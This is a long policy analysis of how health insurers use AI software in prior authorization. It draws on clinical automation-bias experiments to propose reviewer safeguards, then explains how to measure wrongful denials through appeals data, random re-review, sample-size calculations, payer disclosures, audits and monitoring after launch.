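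In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each clinician treated three patients alone and then six with an AI model that estimated the likelihood of three possible causes. Some clinicians saw all the estimates. For the rest, the system hid the estimates likely to mislead, nearly all of which were wrong, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

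| For the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong | No AI | AI estimate shown | AI estimate hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong estimates clearly did harm. Every clinician did the three unaided cases first, though, so tiredness could explain a little of the drop.

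In a trial of a lung pathology tool, the AI's answers rarely made pathologists less accurate, mostly because the tool was rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6% of observations. The tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of those 120, or one in ten, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer.

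None of these participants were reviewing insurance requests. A reviewer applies a written policy to a file, which should be easier to check than a diagnosis, since the reviewer can look for a therapy note on page 31. The Pakistani trial also used far more wrong advice than a decent tool would give. But its physicians had more than 12 minutes per patient and knew that someone was assessing their work. An insurance reviewer may have much less time, never meets the patient and rarely learns that a denial was wrong. Mello and colleagues add that claims staff often lack clinical expertise. Wrong advice very probably misleads insurance reviewers too, but the experiments don't show how often.

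### What the reviewer sees first

As a precaution, reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the software's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a software security paper that summarizes the research on people, lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance.

The medical evidence is less clear. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomized 70 US physicians to see a language model's opinion either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using ordinary references. The two orders didn't differ significantly overall, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so the trial mainly measured how well physicians took up good advice, while an insurance reviewer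 also needs protection from bad advice.

Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can still be misled by it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong.

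An insurer can get more from this precaution by using the software only to challenge denials. If the reviewer first judges that the request qualifies, the insurer approves it and never shows the reviewer the software's opinion. If the reviewer first judges that it should be denied, the software then shows any evidence against a denial. Neither trial tested this rule, though it follows from the same reasoning as approve-only automation.

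The software must also finish its search before it receives the reviewer's judgment. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyze each case independently, but its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had the physician's answers, compared with 3% when it went first. A model given a draft denial may likewise just produce reasons to support it.

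### Hiding a recommendation to deny

An insurer can also stop software from recommending denials. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that this helps less than one might expect. Hiding the AI's estimates returned the rate of unneeded treatment to normal, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments. All of them had confirmed beforehand that a hidden estimate implied nothing about the diagnosis, yet many may have taken it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition.

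A reviewer could read a missing recommendation to approve in the same way, and under approve-only automation, every file that reaches a reviewer lacks one. One simple remedy is to tell reviewers what share of their files usually qualifies, which was 69% in the earlier example of 100,000 requests.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a somewhat similar idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with deliberate errors in the advice for three. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. For each case, this group saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the opinions of three other models. It scored 7.6 points higher than the other group, although the true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy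 figure from that of the traffic light.

If the screen hides only the software's opinion, the physician may still see a nurse's recommendation before making a judgment. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI instead of a person. A physician who distrusts software may still accept a colleague's mistake, so the physician should make a first judgment before seeing either opinion.

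### Source pages and their limits

Reviewers can check a page from the chart, but with a summary they have to trust that it includes the right information. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the page with the therapy dates meets that condition, but a paragraph about why the model rated the treatment inadequate doesn't. *AI Consilium* (2026) also cites an earlier experiment in which visual explanations did not cancel the effect of biased AI advice.

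A source can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether the sources beside each AI answer supported it. When the AI was wrong and its sources seemed to support it, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 8 of 23 cases. When the sources gave no support, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25. These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so harder questions could explain part of the gap.

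The same thing could easily happen with an insurance file. A note reading "no physical therapy to date" is evidence against a request, unless the doctor wrote it a week before the therapy began. The link should open the whole page, with its date, inside the full chart. The screen should also list every page that mentions therapy, including those that conflict.

### Reasons, expertise, time and targets

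The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. An insurer should therefore require a written reason for every denial but not for approvals, whatever the software recommended.

The reviewer's reason for a denial should be specific to the patient. "Treatment began on February 16, and the policy requires four weeks" can be checked and disputed, while "not medically necessary" could go in any denial letter. A language model could also write a specific reason, so the reviewer should write it before the software drafts anything. None of these experiments tested whether a written reason prevents wrongful denials, and some reviewers would no doubt paste in the same few sentences.

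The evidence for matching the reviewer's specialty to the case is indirect, because most studies compare levels of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In a smaller study with nine readers, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings strongly influenced the inexperienced readers but not the very experienced ones. A pain specialist is probably harder to mislead about a spinal injection than a retired pediatrician would be, but the mammogram results suggest that expertise alone is not enough protection. Specialists are also scarce, so an insurer might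 have them review only the files that another clinician would deny.

More time helps, though perhaps less than critics of quick reviews expect. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct estimate in about 7% of cases. A time limit made these errors larger but not more frequent. The Pakistani physicians had more than 12 minutes for each patient, and the flawed advice still misled them. A reviewer needs enough time to read the file, which Cigna's 1.2-second average didn't allow, but that time won't protect a reviewer who sees the wrong answer first. If a proper reading takes 15 minutes, a reviewer can handle 32 files in eight hours, and the insurer has to set the workload accordingly.

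No clinical experiment supports removing denial targets, but the pressure on naviHealth's coordinators to match predicted stays is enough evidence that targets can defeat every other safeguard. Even a target that doesn't mention denials can have this effect. If a reviewer must close 40 files a day and denying is quicker than approving, the quota rewards denials. The insurer should also not judge reviewers' performance by how often they agree with the software.

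### A file without a summary

Mello and colleagues go further, proposing that a medical professional assess complex requests without an AI summary or an AI recommendation to deny. They accept that this would save less time. They also want insurers to apply the highest scrutiny to tools that could wrongly signal that a request can't be approved. Their policy brief gives no figures for the time a summary saves or the errors people make without one, so the proposal rests on reasoning about bias.

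Suppose a summary cuts the reading time for a long file from 20 minutes to eight, and a reviewer costs $120 an hour. The insurer saves $24 per file, and it keeps that saving even if the summary leads to a wrongful denial. If a wrongful denial costs the patient $1,000, the summary does more harm than good once it causes more than 24 extra wrongful denials per 1,000 files. If the harm is $50,000, as with the missed rehabilitation in the earlier example, one extra wrongful denial in about 2,000 files is enough.

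But reviewers also miss things in long files. At the end of a shift, a reviewer may skim past a therapy note on page 31 that software would have found. Suppose reviewers working alone overlook the decisive page in 50 of 1,000 files, and reviewers with summaries overlook it in 20. Banning summaries would then cause up to 30 more wrongful denials per 1,000 files.

An insurer has to measure both rates on its own files. It could borrow the design of *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026). In that study, one pair of chart reviewers received only the clinical notes, and another pair received a language model's initial assessment with its evidence. The researchers checked both pairs' answers against a specialist's and asked how long each chart took.

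Until such results exist, an insurer can keep most of the benefit of software without having it summarize the case. The software can put the pages in date order, make scans searchable and list every page that mentions each criterion. It can also search again for favorable evidence when the reviewer is about to deny. This departs from a strict reading of the Stanford proposal, because an index is also a selection, and a reviewer may never open the pages it omits. But an index doesn't give the reviewer a conclusion to agree with. The recommendation to deny is most worth banning, since a reviewer can do the whole job without it.

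### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. The second is that, by relying on this oversight, the policies legitimize the use of faulty algorithms and give the public a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, frontline staff are blamed instead of the people who chose the system.

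The argument fits health insurance well. Insurers usually reply that a clinician made the decision, which draws attention away from whether the software was fit for use. The safeguards above could be used the same way, since an insurer could point to thousands of recorded first judgments and written reasons even if many of its denials were wrong. Green lists written justifications for overriding an algorithm among the measures researchers still need to evaluate. In an interview summarized by Hindi (2025), Green adds that overseers are often "on a tight schedule".

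Green would rely on institutions instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could start. CMS could have done this for WISeR. Private insurers don't answer to voters, so a state insurance regulator would have to take the public's place, perhaps by requiring a trial with and without the software before an insurer may use it on files that could end in denial.

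This would be a better test than a signature, but it wouldn't justify dropping the requirement for a person. Even a well-tested system will get some patients wrong, and approving the system as a whole doesn't help them. If a state repealed its clinician rule before it had a regulator able to judge such trials, patients would have neither protection.

### When the software is more accurate than the reviewer

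A harder objection is that the person may now be the weaker judge. In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues, 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans, some with help from GPT-5.4. Physicians who had this help wrote better plans but still scored below the leading models working alone, partly because they left out good suggestions from the AI. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them brought gains where the AI did not outperform people. If software becomes better than reviewers at applying coverage policies, requiring a human to decide could make decisions less accurate.

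Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a check on denials, because a reviewer may well lower it and still prevent enough harm to justify the cost. Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. A reviewer overturns 60 of the wrong ones but also, by mistake, 90 of the correct ones. Errors rise from 100 to 130, but 60 more patients receive care they are entitled to. If each review costs $40 and each wrongful approval costs $1,000, the total is $130,000, which is worth paying if a wrongful denial does more than about $2,170 of harm.

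This works only because the reviewer in the example can overturn denials but can't add any. If someone less accurate than the software also reviewed requests it would rightly have approved, they would deny some of them. Better software is therefore a good reason to automate more approvals, but a much weaker reason to automate denials.

Preventing each wrongful denial costs more as the software improves. If only 10 of its 1,000 proposed denials were wrong and the reviewer's habits stayed the same, reviews would save six patients from a wrongful denial at a cost of $139,000, or about $23,000 per patient. That is still reasonable for rehabilitation after a stroke, but hard to defend for a cheap blood test. At that point, the case for requiring a human reviewer depends on other arguments.

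A named reviewer adds accountability only if the reviewer had the power to decide otherwise. A physician can lose a license and software can't, which is some reason to require a human reviewer, but a court can hold the insurer liable whether or not anyone signed the denial. Green also warns that a signature can turn a junior physician into the scapegoat for a system that someone else bought.

A better argument is that patients need to be able to contest decisions. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that even when an official has good judgment, the person affected needs room to understand, question and reshape the decision. A patient may have a condition that the policy never anticipated, such as a kidney disease that rules out the drugs it requires. Someone has to hear this and have the authority to make an exception. Appeals, which an insurer might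 say exist for that purpose, aren't enough because few patients appeal. If a person becomes involved only on appeal, most patients' cases never reach one. Nor is it enough for a reviewer to sign denials if patients can't reach that reviewer.

The remaining argument is the insurer's financial interest. The insurer chooses the software, sets its thresholds and holds the data that would show whether it is accurate. According to Stanford Health Policy, Mello complains that insurers "haven't shared the information that would validate their claims". An insurer's claim that its software outperforms its physicians therefore needs outside confirmation. Managers can lower a software threshold without persuading anyone. They can also put pressure on the physicians, who work for the insurer too, but employees can object, resign or talk to a reporter, and much of what is known about nH Predict came from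 former employees.

Contestability and financial interest together justify keeping a person in charge of denials even where the software is very accurate, at least when the patient could not make up the lost care later. For small claims after treatment, a state could reasonably require less human control if an outside body had tested the software and the patient could easily get a person to review the decision.

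### One denial from arrival to letter

The following invented case combines these choices. On Monday, March 2, a clinic requests a first steroid injection for a patient with pain down one leg. The insurer's policy requires four weeks of other treatment for the current episode.

| Day | What the software does | What people do | What the insurer records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Matches the request to the member and lists the pages that mention each criterion. It finds ibuprofen from February 16 on page 6 and six weeks of physical therapy in 2023 on page 31. It can't approve, so it passes on the file with no score or recommendation. | Nothing yet | Arrival time, policy version, pages found |
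| Tuesday morning | Shows the policy and the full file with its index | A pain physician reads the file and judges that the patient has nerve pain but has not had four weeks of treatment | The first judgment, its reason and the time spent |
| Tuesday, before any denial | Shows the results of a separate search for evidence in the patient's favor. Page 12 mentions a chiropractor but gives no dates. | The physician opens page 12 and asks for the dates | What the search found and whether the physician's view changed |
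| Wednesday | Keeps the seven-day clock running | An employee phones the clinic and learns that the chiropractor's treatment began on February 18 and that the leg is not weak. The patient's doctor declines a call with the physician. | Who called, who answered and what they said |
| Thursday | Puts the physician's reason into a letter in plain language | The physician decides to deny, checks the letter against the file and signs it | The final reason and any changes to the draft |

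The software's contribution on Tuesday might have changed the result. If the chiropractor had started treatment in January, the patient would have qualified and the physician would have approved the request. The date on page 31 is just as important, because it shows that the six weeks of therapy were for an earlier episode.

The letter explains that treatment for this episode began on February 16, that the therapy in 2023 doesn't count toward the four weeks, and that the patient will meet the requirement on March 16 if the pain continues. It discloses that software searched the file and names the physician who made the decision. It also explains how to appeal and by when. A different physician would hear the appeal and read the file before seeing the first decision.

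The direct number of the employee who phoned the clinic appears near the top. That employee can see the whole file, arrange an interpreter, accept a photograph of a missing page and reopen the case without a formal appeal. Suppose the patient calls on Friday because their leg has become weak. The employee doesn't have to judge what the weakness means, but must tell the patient to contact their doctor at once and send the case to a physician that day, marked urgent. The physician can then approve the injection or discuss with the patient's doctor whether the patient needs something else.

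If the patient doesn't call, the software sends the clinic a message on March 16 asking whether the pain and treatment have continued. The clinic confirms both, and the software approves the injection without asking for the records again.

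## Measuring errors, delays and wrongful denials

An insurer can follow a careful procedure for every denial and still refuse care that patients are entitled to. To find out how often this happens, someone has to check a set of decisions against the patients' files. Insurers, regulators and critics more often cite the overturn rate, because every appeals process already produces one.

### What appeals can show

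KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) provides the latest full counts for Medicare Advantage. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals fully or partly succeeded. That makes roughly 380,000 reversals, compared with 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

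The 80.7% figure is the share of appealed denials that insurers reversed, not the share of all denials that were wrong. Suppose patients appeal 12 of 100 denials and insurers reverse 82% of those, which is close to the real rates. About 10 denials are then known to be wrong, and two were upheld. The other 88 were never appealed and could all be right or all be wrong, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 10% to 98%. As with the "90% error rate" of nH Predict, the appealed cases are probably the stronger ones, so the true share is likely to be well below 82%, but it's impossible to tell from appeals how far below.

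Even the 10 reversed denials may not all have been errors. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document the insurer needed. An insurer may also reverse a denial for reasons unrelated to the patient. If a Medicare Advantage plan rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a loss there hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* suggests that some plans may prefer to reverse the denial first. Medicaid and marketplace plans face no automatic outside review, which may help explain their lower overturn rates. Such a plan could improve its overturn rate by rejecting more appeals.

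Overturn rates are more useful for deciding where to look for errors than for measuring them. HHS OIG, the federal health department's inspector general, studied 19 Medicare Advantage insurers' decisions from June 2024. Patients appealed 18% of denials for skilled nursing facilities and won 95% of those appeals, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). For inpatient rehabilitation, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* gives an overall overturn rate of 43%, with individual insurers between 14% and 86%. The insurer at 14% may decide well the first time, or it may fail to correct its mistakes on appeal.

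New York and California also publish the decisions of independent reviewers. Gartner (2025), in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, notes that among state-regulated commercial plans in California, more than 80% of appealed denials of one hepatitis C drug were reversed. A reversal rate that high is a good reason to review unappealed denials of the same drug.

### Re-reviewing a random sample

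A better method is to draw a random sample from all denials, appealed or not, and have independent clinicians decide each case again. They should not see the original decision, the software's output or whether the patient appealed. The sample should also include some approved requests, because clinicians who reviewed only denials could guess the original decision. Reviewing approved requests also shows how often the insurer approves care by mistake.

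The best example so far, though not blind, is HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Coding experts and physicians examined 247 authorization requests that 15 large insurers had denied in the first week of June 2019. They estimated that 13.3% of such denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%), which amounts to 1,631 wrongful denials in one week. Insurers had reversed only about 343 of these within three months, so roughly four in five still stood.

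The design of HHS OIG's review probably made its estimate of wrongful denials somewhat low. HHS OIG accepted a denial if one physician thought the care unnecessary, but if the physician thought it necessary, a panel of three had to agree. The reviewers also saw the insurer's reasons for the denial. Many of the errors came from insurers' own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. Medicare has restricted such criteria since 2024, so the rate may have changed.

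The study also supports the point that a reversal isn't always an admission of error. KFF's figures imply that insurers reversed at least 6% of all their 2019 denials on appeal, while HHS OIG estimated that only 2.8% were both wrong and reversed within three months. New documents may well account for many of the reversals, although the two sources cover different sets of insurers and the 2.8% is imprecise.

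Re-reviewers make mistakes too, and when most denials are correct, those mistakes inflate the measured error rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 denials are wrong. A re-reviewer who recognizes 90% of the wrong denials but also calls 5% of the correct ones wrong will report about 93 errors, nearly twice the true number. A panel should settle the cases where the re-reviewer and the insurer disagree. It should also read some of the cases where they agree, because otherwise it will miss wrongful denials that the re-reviewer upheld, and its corrections can only lower the measured rate.

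Finally, the re-reviewer should judge each case twice, first from the file as it stood on the day of the decision and then from the clinic's full chart. If the therapy notes were lost in faxing, the denial may have been correct given the file but wrong for the patient, and an insurer that checks only its own files will miss that error.

### How many files to read

If a share p of denials is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen denials contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5% and n is 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 0.05. Reading 59 denials therefore gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

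Finding one error is enough to refute a claim that errors never happen, but it is little evidence of how common they are. If a sample of 59 files contains one error, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 9%. The margin of error for an estimated rate is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimated rate and n is the number of files, so halving the margin takes four times as many files.

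| What the insurer wants to know | Files to re-review |
| --- | --- |
| Whether there are any errors, if 5% of denials are wrong | 59 |
| Whether there are any errors, if 1% of denials are wrong | 299 |
| The error rate to within two percentage points, if it is near 5% | About 460 |
| The error rate to within one percentage point, if it is near 5% | About 1,825 |
| Whether two groups' error rates differ, if they are 5% and 10% | About 430 from each group |

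The last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These numbers hardly depend on how many denials the insurer issues. At the $40 per review used in earlier examples, reviewing 460 files would cost about $18,000, which a large insurer can easily afford every quarter.

Auditors need a random sample of denials to work out the overall error rate. If they pick the most suspicious denials, they will find more errors per file, but they can't calculate the overall rate from them. Medicare's auditors check a sample of each audited insurer's denials, but HHS OIG notes that CMS doesn't calculate a rate of inappropriate denials from these checks.

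### Checking how reviewers work

Re-reviewing denials shows how many were wrong but not why. Records of the original reviewers' work can help explain the errors, but if an insurer sets targets for measures based on those records, the numbers will soon become misleading.

Time per review runs from when a reviewer opens a file to when they decide the case. Very short times are revealing, as at Cigna, but an average can hide them. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of nine files and 20 minutes on a tenth averages more than two minutes. The insurer should therefore report the share of denials that took less than, say, a minute. Because reviewers can leave a file open while they answer email, the log should also record which pages they opened.

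The agreement rate is the share of files on which the reviewer and the software reach the same result. A high rate can mean good software or careless review. A company could also lower the rate to make its reviewers look independent, by having them overrule the software on a few inexpensive requests.

Planted test cases measure whether reviewers notice when the software is wrong. The insurer takes an old request with a settled answer, changes the identifying details, adds a mistake such as an index that omits the therapy notes, and puts the file in the ordinary queue. It then measures the share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch. Managers can inflate this share by planting obvious mistakes, and reviewers can warn each other about a familiar file, so an outsider should choose the cases and replace them often. A reviewer who catches eight of ten mistakes could have a true catch rate anywhere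 between about 44% and 97%, so the results are better for judging a whole department than for ranking its staff.

### Delays, resubmissions and abandoned care

Time to decision should be measured from when the request first arrives until the doctor and patient receive the answer. An insurer can make this time appear shorter by restarting the clock whenever it asks for a document, or by denying an incomplete request on the last day and inviting a new one. The insurer may already have the documents it says are missing. HHS OIG describes an insurer that refused a bladder injection for lack of information about earlier treatment, although those records were in the file. Fast automatic approvals can lower the median and hide long waits, so the insurer should also report how long the slowest 5% of decisions take.

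Resubmissions distort denial rates. Suppose 100 patients each request an injection and the insurer refuses 30 of them. If all 30 resubmit and succeed, the insurer has denied 30 of 130 requests, or 23%, although it first refused 30% of the patients. It could reduce the rate to zero by recording the 30 refusals as "returned, incomplete". Both problems can be avoided by counting patients instead of requests, and measuring the share who needed more than one attempt and the time from their first request to their last answer.

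To measure abandoned care, an insurer can count the patients who requested a service but have no claim for it 90 days later. Correct denials should also leave no claim, so the count matters most for requests that were eventually approved, requests that the clinic withdrew, and denials that re-review finds wrong. An insurer could hide abandoned care by phoning clinics to suggest they withdraw weak requests, because withdrawn requests aren't counted as denials or delays. The count also includes patients who paid for the treatment themselves or changed insurers, so someone should call a sample of the patients counted and ask what happened.

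All of these measures can differ between groups of patients. HHS OIG found that insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from nursing home residents, compared with 11% from everyone else. The gap is large enough to need an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the residents' denials were wrong, because their needs may differ. Comparing the groups' error rates under blind re-review would be a better test. Combining services can also hide a gap, because an insurer that wrongly denies one group more rehabilitation and another group more scans may have the same overall rate for both.

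### What insurers published in 2026

The 2024 federal rule on prior authorization also requires payers to publish yearly figures on their websites. The first set, for 2025, was due by March 31, 2026. KFF collected the figures of the largest insurers, which differed widely within each market:

| Market | Standard requests denied, average | Lowest and highest insurer | Appealed denials overturned, average | Lowest and highest insurer |
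| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 5% and 17% | 67% | 40% and over 90% |
| Managed Medicaid | 14% | 2% and 23% | 47% | 22% and 81% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 3% and 25% | 43% | 16% and 54% |

Payers have to publish percentages but not the counts behind them, including how many denials patients appealed. As a result, nobody can work out even a lower bound on wrong denials for most Medicaid and marketplace plans. An insurer that reports overturning 0% of appeals may have rejected them all or received none.

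Without counts, denial rates can also give the wrong impression of what patients experience. The separate Medicare Advantage data for 2024 do include counts, and KFF's figures for four insurers show the problem:

| Insurer | Requests per enrollee | Requests denied | Denials per 100 enrollees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UnitedHealth Group | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance Health | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
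| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times Elevance's, but the two insurers issued about the same number of denials per member because Elevance required approval far more often. Centene's denial rate was slightly lower than UnitedHealth's, but it issued nearly three times as many denials per member.

The lack of counts also makes it hard to tell whether denials have increased. The average Medicare Advantage denial rate was 7.7% for 2024 and 12% for 2025, but KFF had to weight the 2025 figures by enrollment, which gives more influence to insurers with few requests and high denial rates. The 2025 average also covers only standard requests to the largest insurers.

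The rule doesn't require figures by type of service or reasons for denials, and it leaves out drugs. An insurer can therefore deny half of all rehabilitation requests and still report a low denial rate if it approves nearly every scan. Payers must report average and median response times, but not how often they miss deadlines. Most payers didn't use CMS's optional template, and KFF couldn't find the marketplace figures for CVS. Self-insured employer plans don't publish these figures.

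Some of this may improve. In July 2026 CMS issued a new template for 2027 reporting, in which it states that it expects counts but doesn't require them. A proposed rule would make counts mandatory and add figures for drugs, but it still wouldn't require figures for each type of service. CMS is collecting service-level data from Medicare Advantage plans in a voluntary pilot and intends to require it from 2027. HHS OIG wants CMS to also regularly collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled each one. An insurer's overall denial rate would not show whether a contractor denies more requests than the insurer does itself. In OIG's skilled nursing data, naviHealth denied 14% of requests, compared with 11% when insurers reviewed requests themselves.

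In 2025 Massachusetts made insurers report authorization requests by type of service. The state later banned authorization requirements for many in-network services, including physical therapy, partly because the data showed that insurers approved most of those requests.

### UnitedHealth's audit

On November 12, 2026, UnitedHealth Group released an outside review of its insurance business, UnitedHealthcare. The company had hired FTI Consulting and Rubrum Advising to study how UnitedHealthcare writes and updates its medical policies, which set out when it covers a treatment. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Care Services Management Report and Context*, the consultants examined nine policies and found that research supported all of them. They did not examine any individual denials.

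*UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Parduhn, 2026) points out that the review didn't cover how the company applies its policies to the more than 48 million people in its plans. A policy may correctly require four weeks of treatment before an injection, but a patient who meets that requirement can still be wrongly denied if the reviewer overlooks the evidence in their records. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) notes in *United Health Care Undergoes Audit of its Medical Policy Development Process* that the consultants who conducted the review also didn't test whether the company's internal controls work.

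The review did find one practice that other insurers could copy. Every month, the policy team receives a report on appeals and overturned decisions and looks for signs that a policy is unclear, that reviewers misread it or that the medical evidence has changed. But the team learns only about denials that someone appealed. The consultants found some policies long, dense and difficult to use, and a doctor who can't tell from the policy that a patient qualifies is unlikely to appeal.

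UnitedHealth has commissioned a random check of individual cases, though it covered diagnoses rather than denials. Medicare pays private plans more for sicker members, and the company wanted to know whether medical records supported the diagnoses from its home visits. FTI took a random sample of 200 visits with 494 diagnoses, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Risk Assessment Report and Context*. It found support for 96.6% of the diagnoses at first, and for 99% after rechecking the 17 that had failed. Because FTI rechecked only the failures, the percentage could only rise. Still, the same approach would work for denials. If 13% of UnitedHealthcare's denials were wrong, a random sample of 200 would estimate that rate to within about five points.

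Regulators already expect this kind of check in mental health coverage, where insurers must show that their limits are no stricter than those on other medical care. Connecticut's *2024 Nonquantitative Treatment Limitation Report* describes comparing the limits "as written" and "in operation", and comparing their outcomes. A state could require the same comparison for all medical denials.

### Monitoring after launch

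Software that worked well when an insurer bought it can start making mistakes when a coverage rule changes, and it will repeat the mistake in every similar case. In one example from HHS OIG, an insurer's system failed to send certain claims to staff and treated an in-network physical therapy provider as out-of-network. The insurer discovered the fault only because OIG had asked about the therapy claim, and then found that it might have affected 163 other claims.

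An insurer can catch many such faults by keeping a set of old requests with settled answers. Before any change to a policy, model or threshold takes effect, the insurer runs the old and new versions on the whole set, and staff read every file where the results differ. If the new version stops approving 30 of 1,000 requests, one person can read all 30 in about a day. When a coverage rule changes, someone must first update the settled answers, or the test will count decisions that follow the old rule as correct.

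Vendors can replace the model inside a product without any action by the insurer. A score of 0.96 from the new model may not mean the same thing as before, so the insurer has to recalibrate its approval threshold. The contract should require notice of updates, access to the old and new versions for testing, and complete logs. Mello and colleagues want health care providers to demand performance data and known limitations from their vendors, and insurers need the same information. Mello and colleagues also recommend collecting users' reports of invented facts, but they doubt that meaningful oversight is realistic at one large insurer with 1,000 AI tools. Such a company should probably start with the tools that can contribute to a denial.

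The state insurance commissioners' 2023 model bulletin tells insurers to adopt written policies on how they use AI and controls that reduce the risk of harm. It also lets regulators request testing and audit records and ask about the outcomes of any AI system. According to KFF, the bulletin is mainly about governance and doesn't set a standard way to measure wrongful denials. California's law goes a little further by requiring insurers to assess their AI tools periodically and revise them for accuracy.

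Citing the commissioners' survey, Mello and colleagues report that "a significant share" of insurers fail to document their models' accuracy or test for bias. Their brief gives no percentage.

To reconstruct what the reviewer saw, an outside auditor needs records for each sampled request, including the file as it stood on the day of the review, the versions of the policy and software in use, everything the software displayed, and the pages the reviewer opened. If the insurer keeps only the latest chart and the current software, the auditor can't tell whether the reviewer overlooked therapy notes or never received them. The auditor, rather than the insurer, should draw the sample from a complete list that includes withdrawn and returned requests. Before reading any files, the auditor should check that the number of requests on the list matches the number the insurer received.
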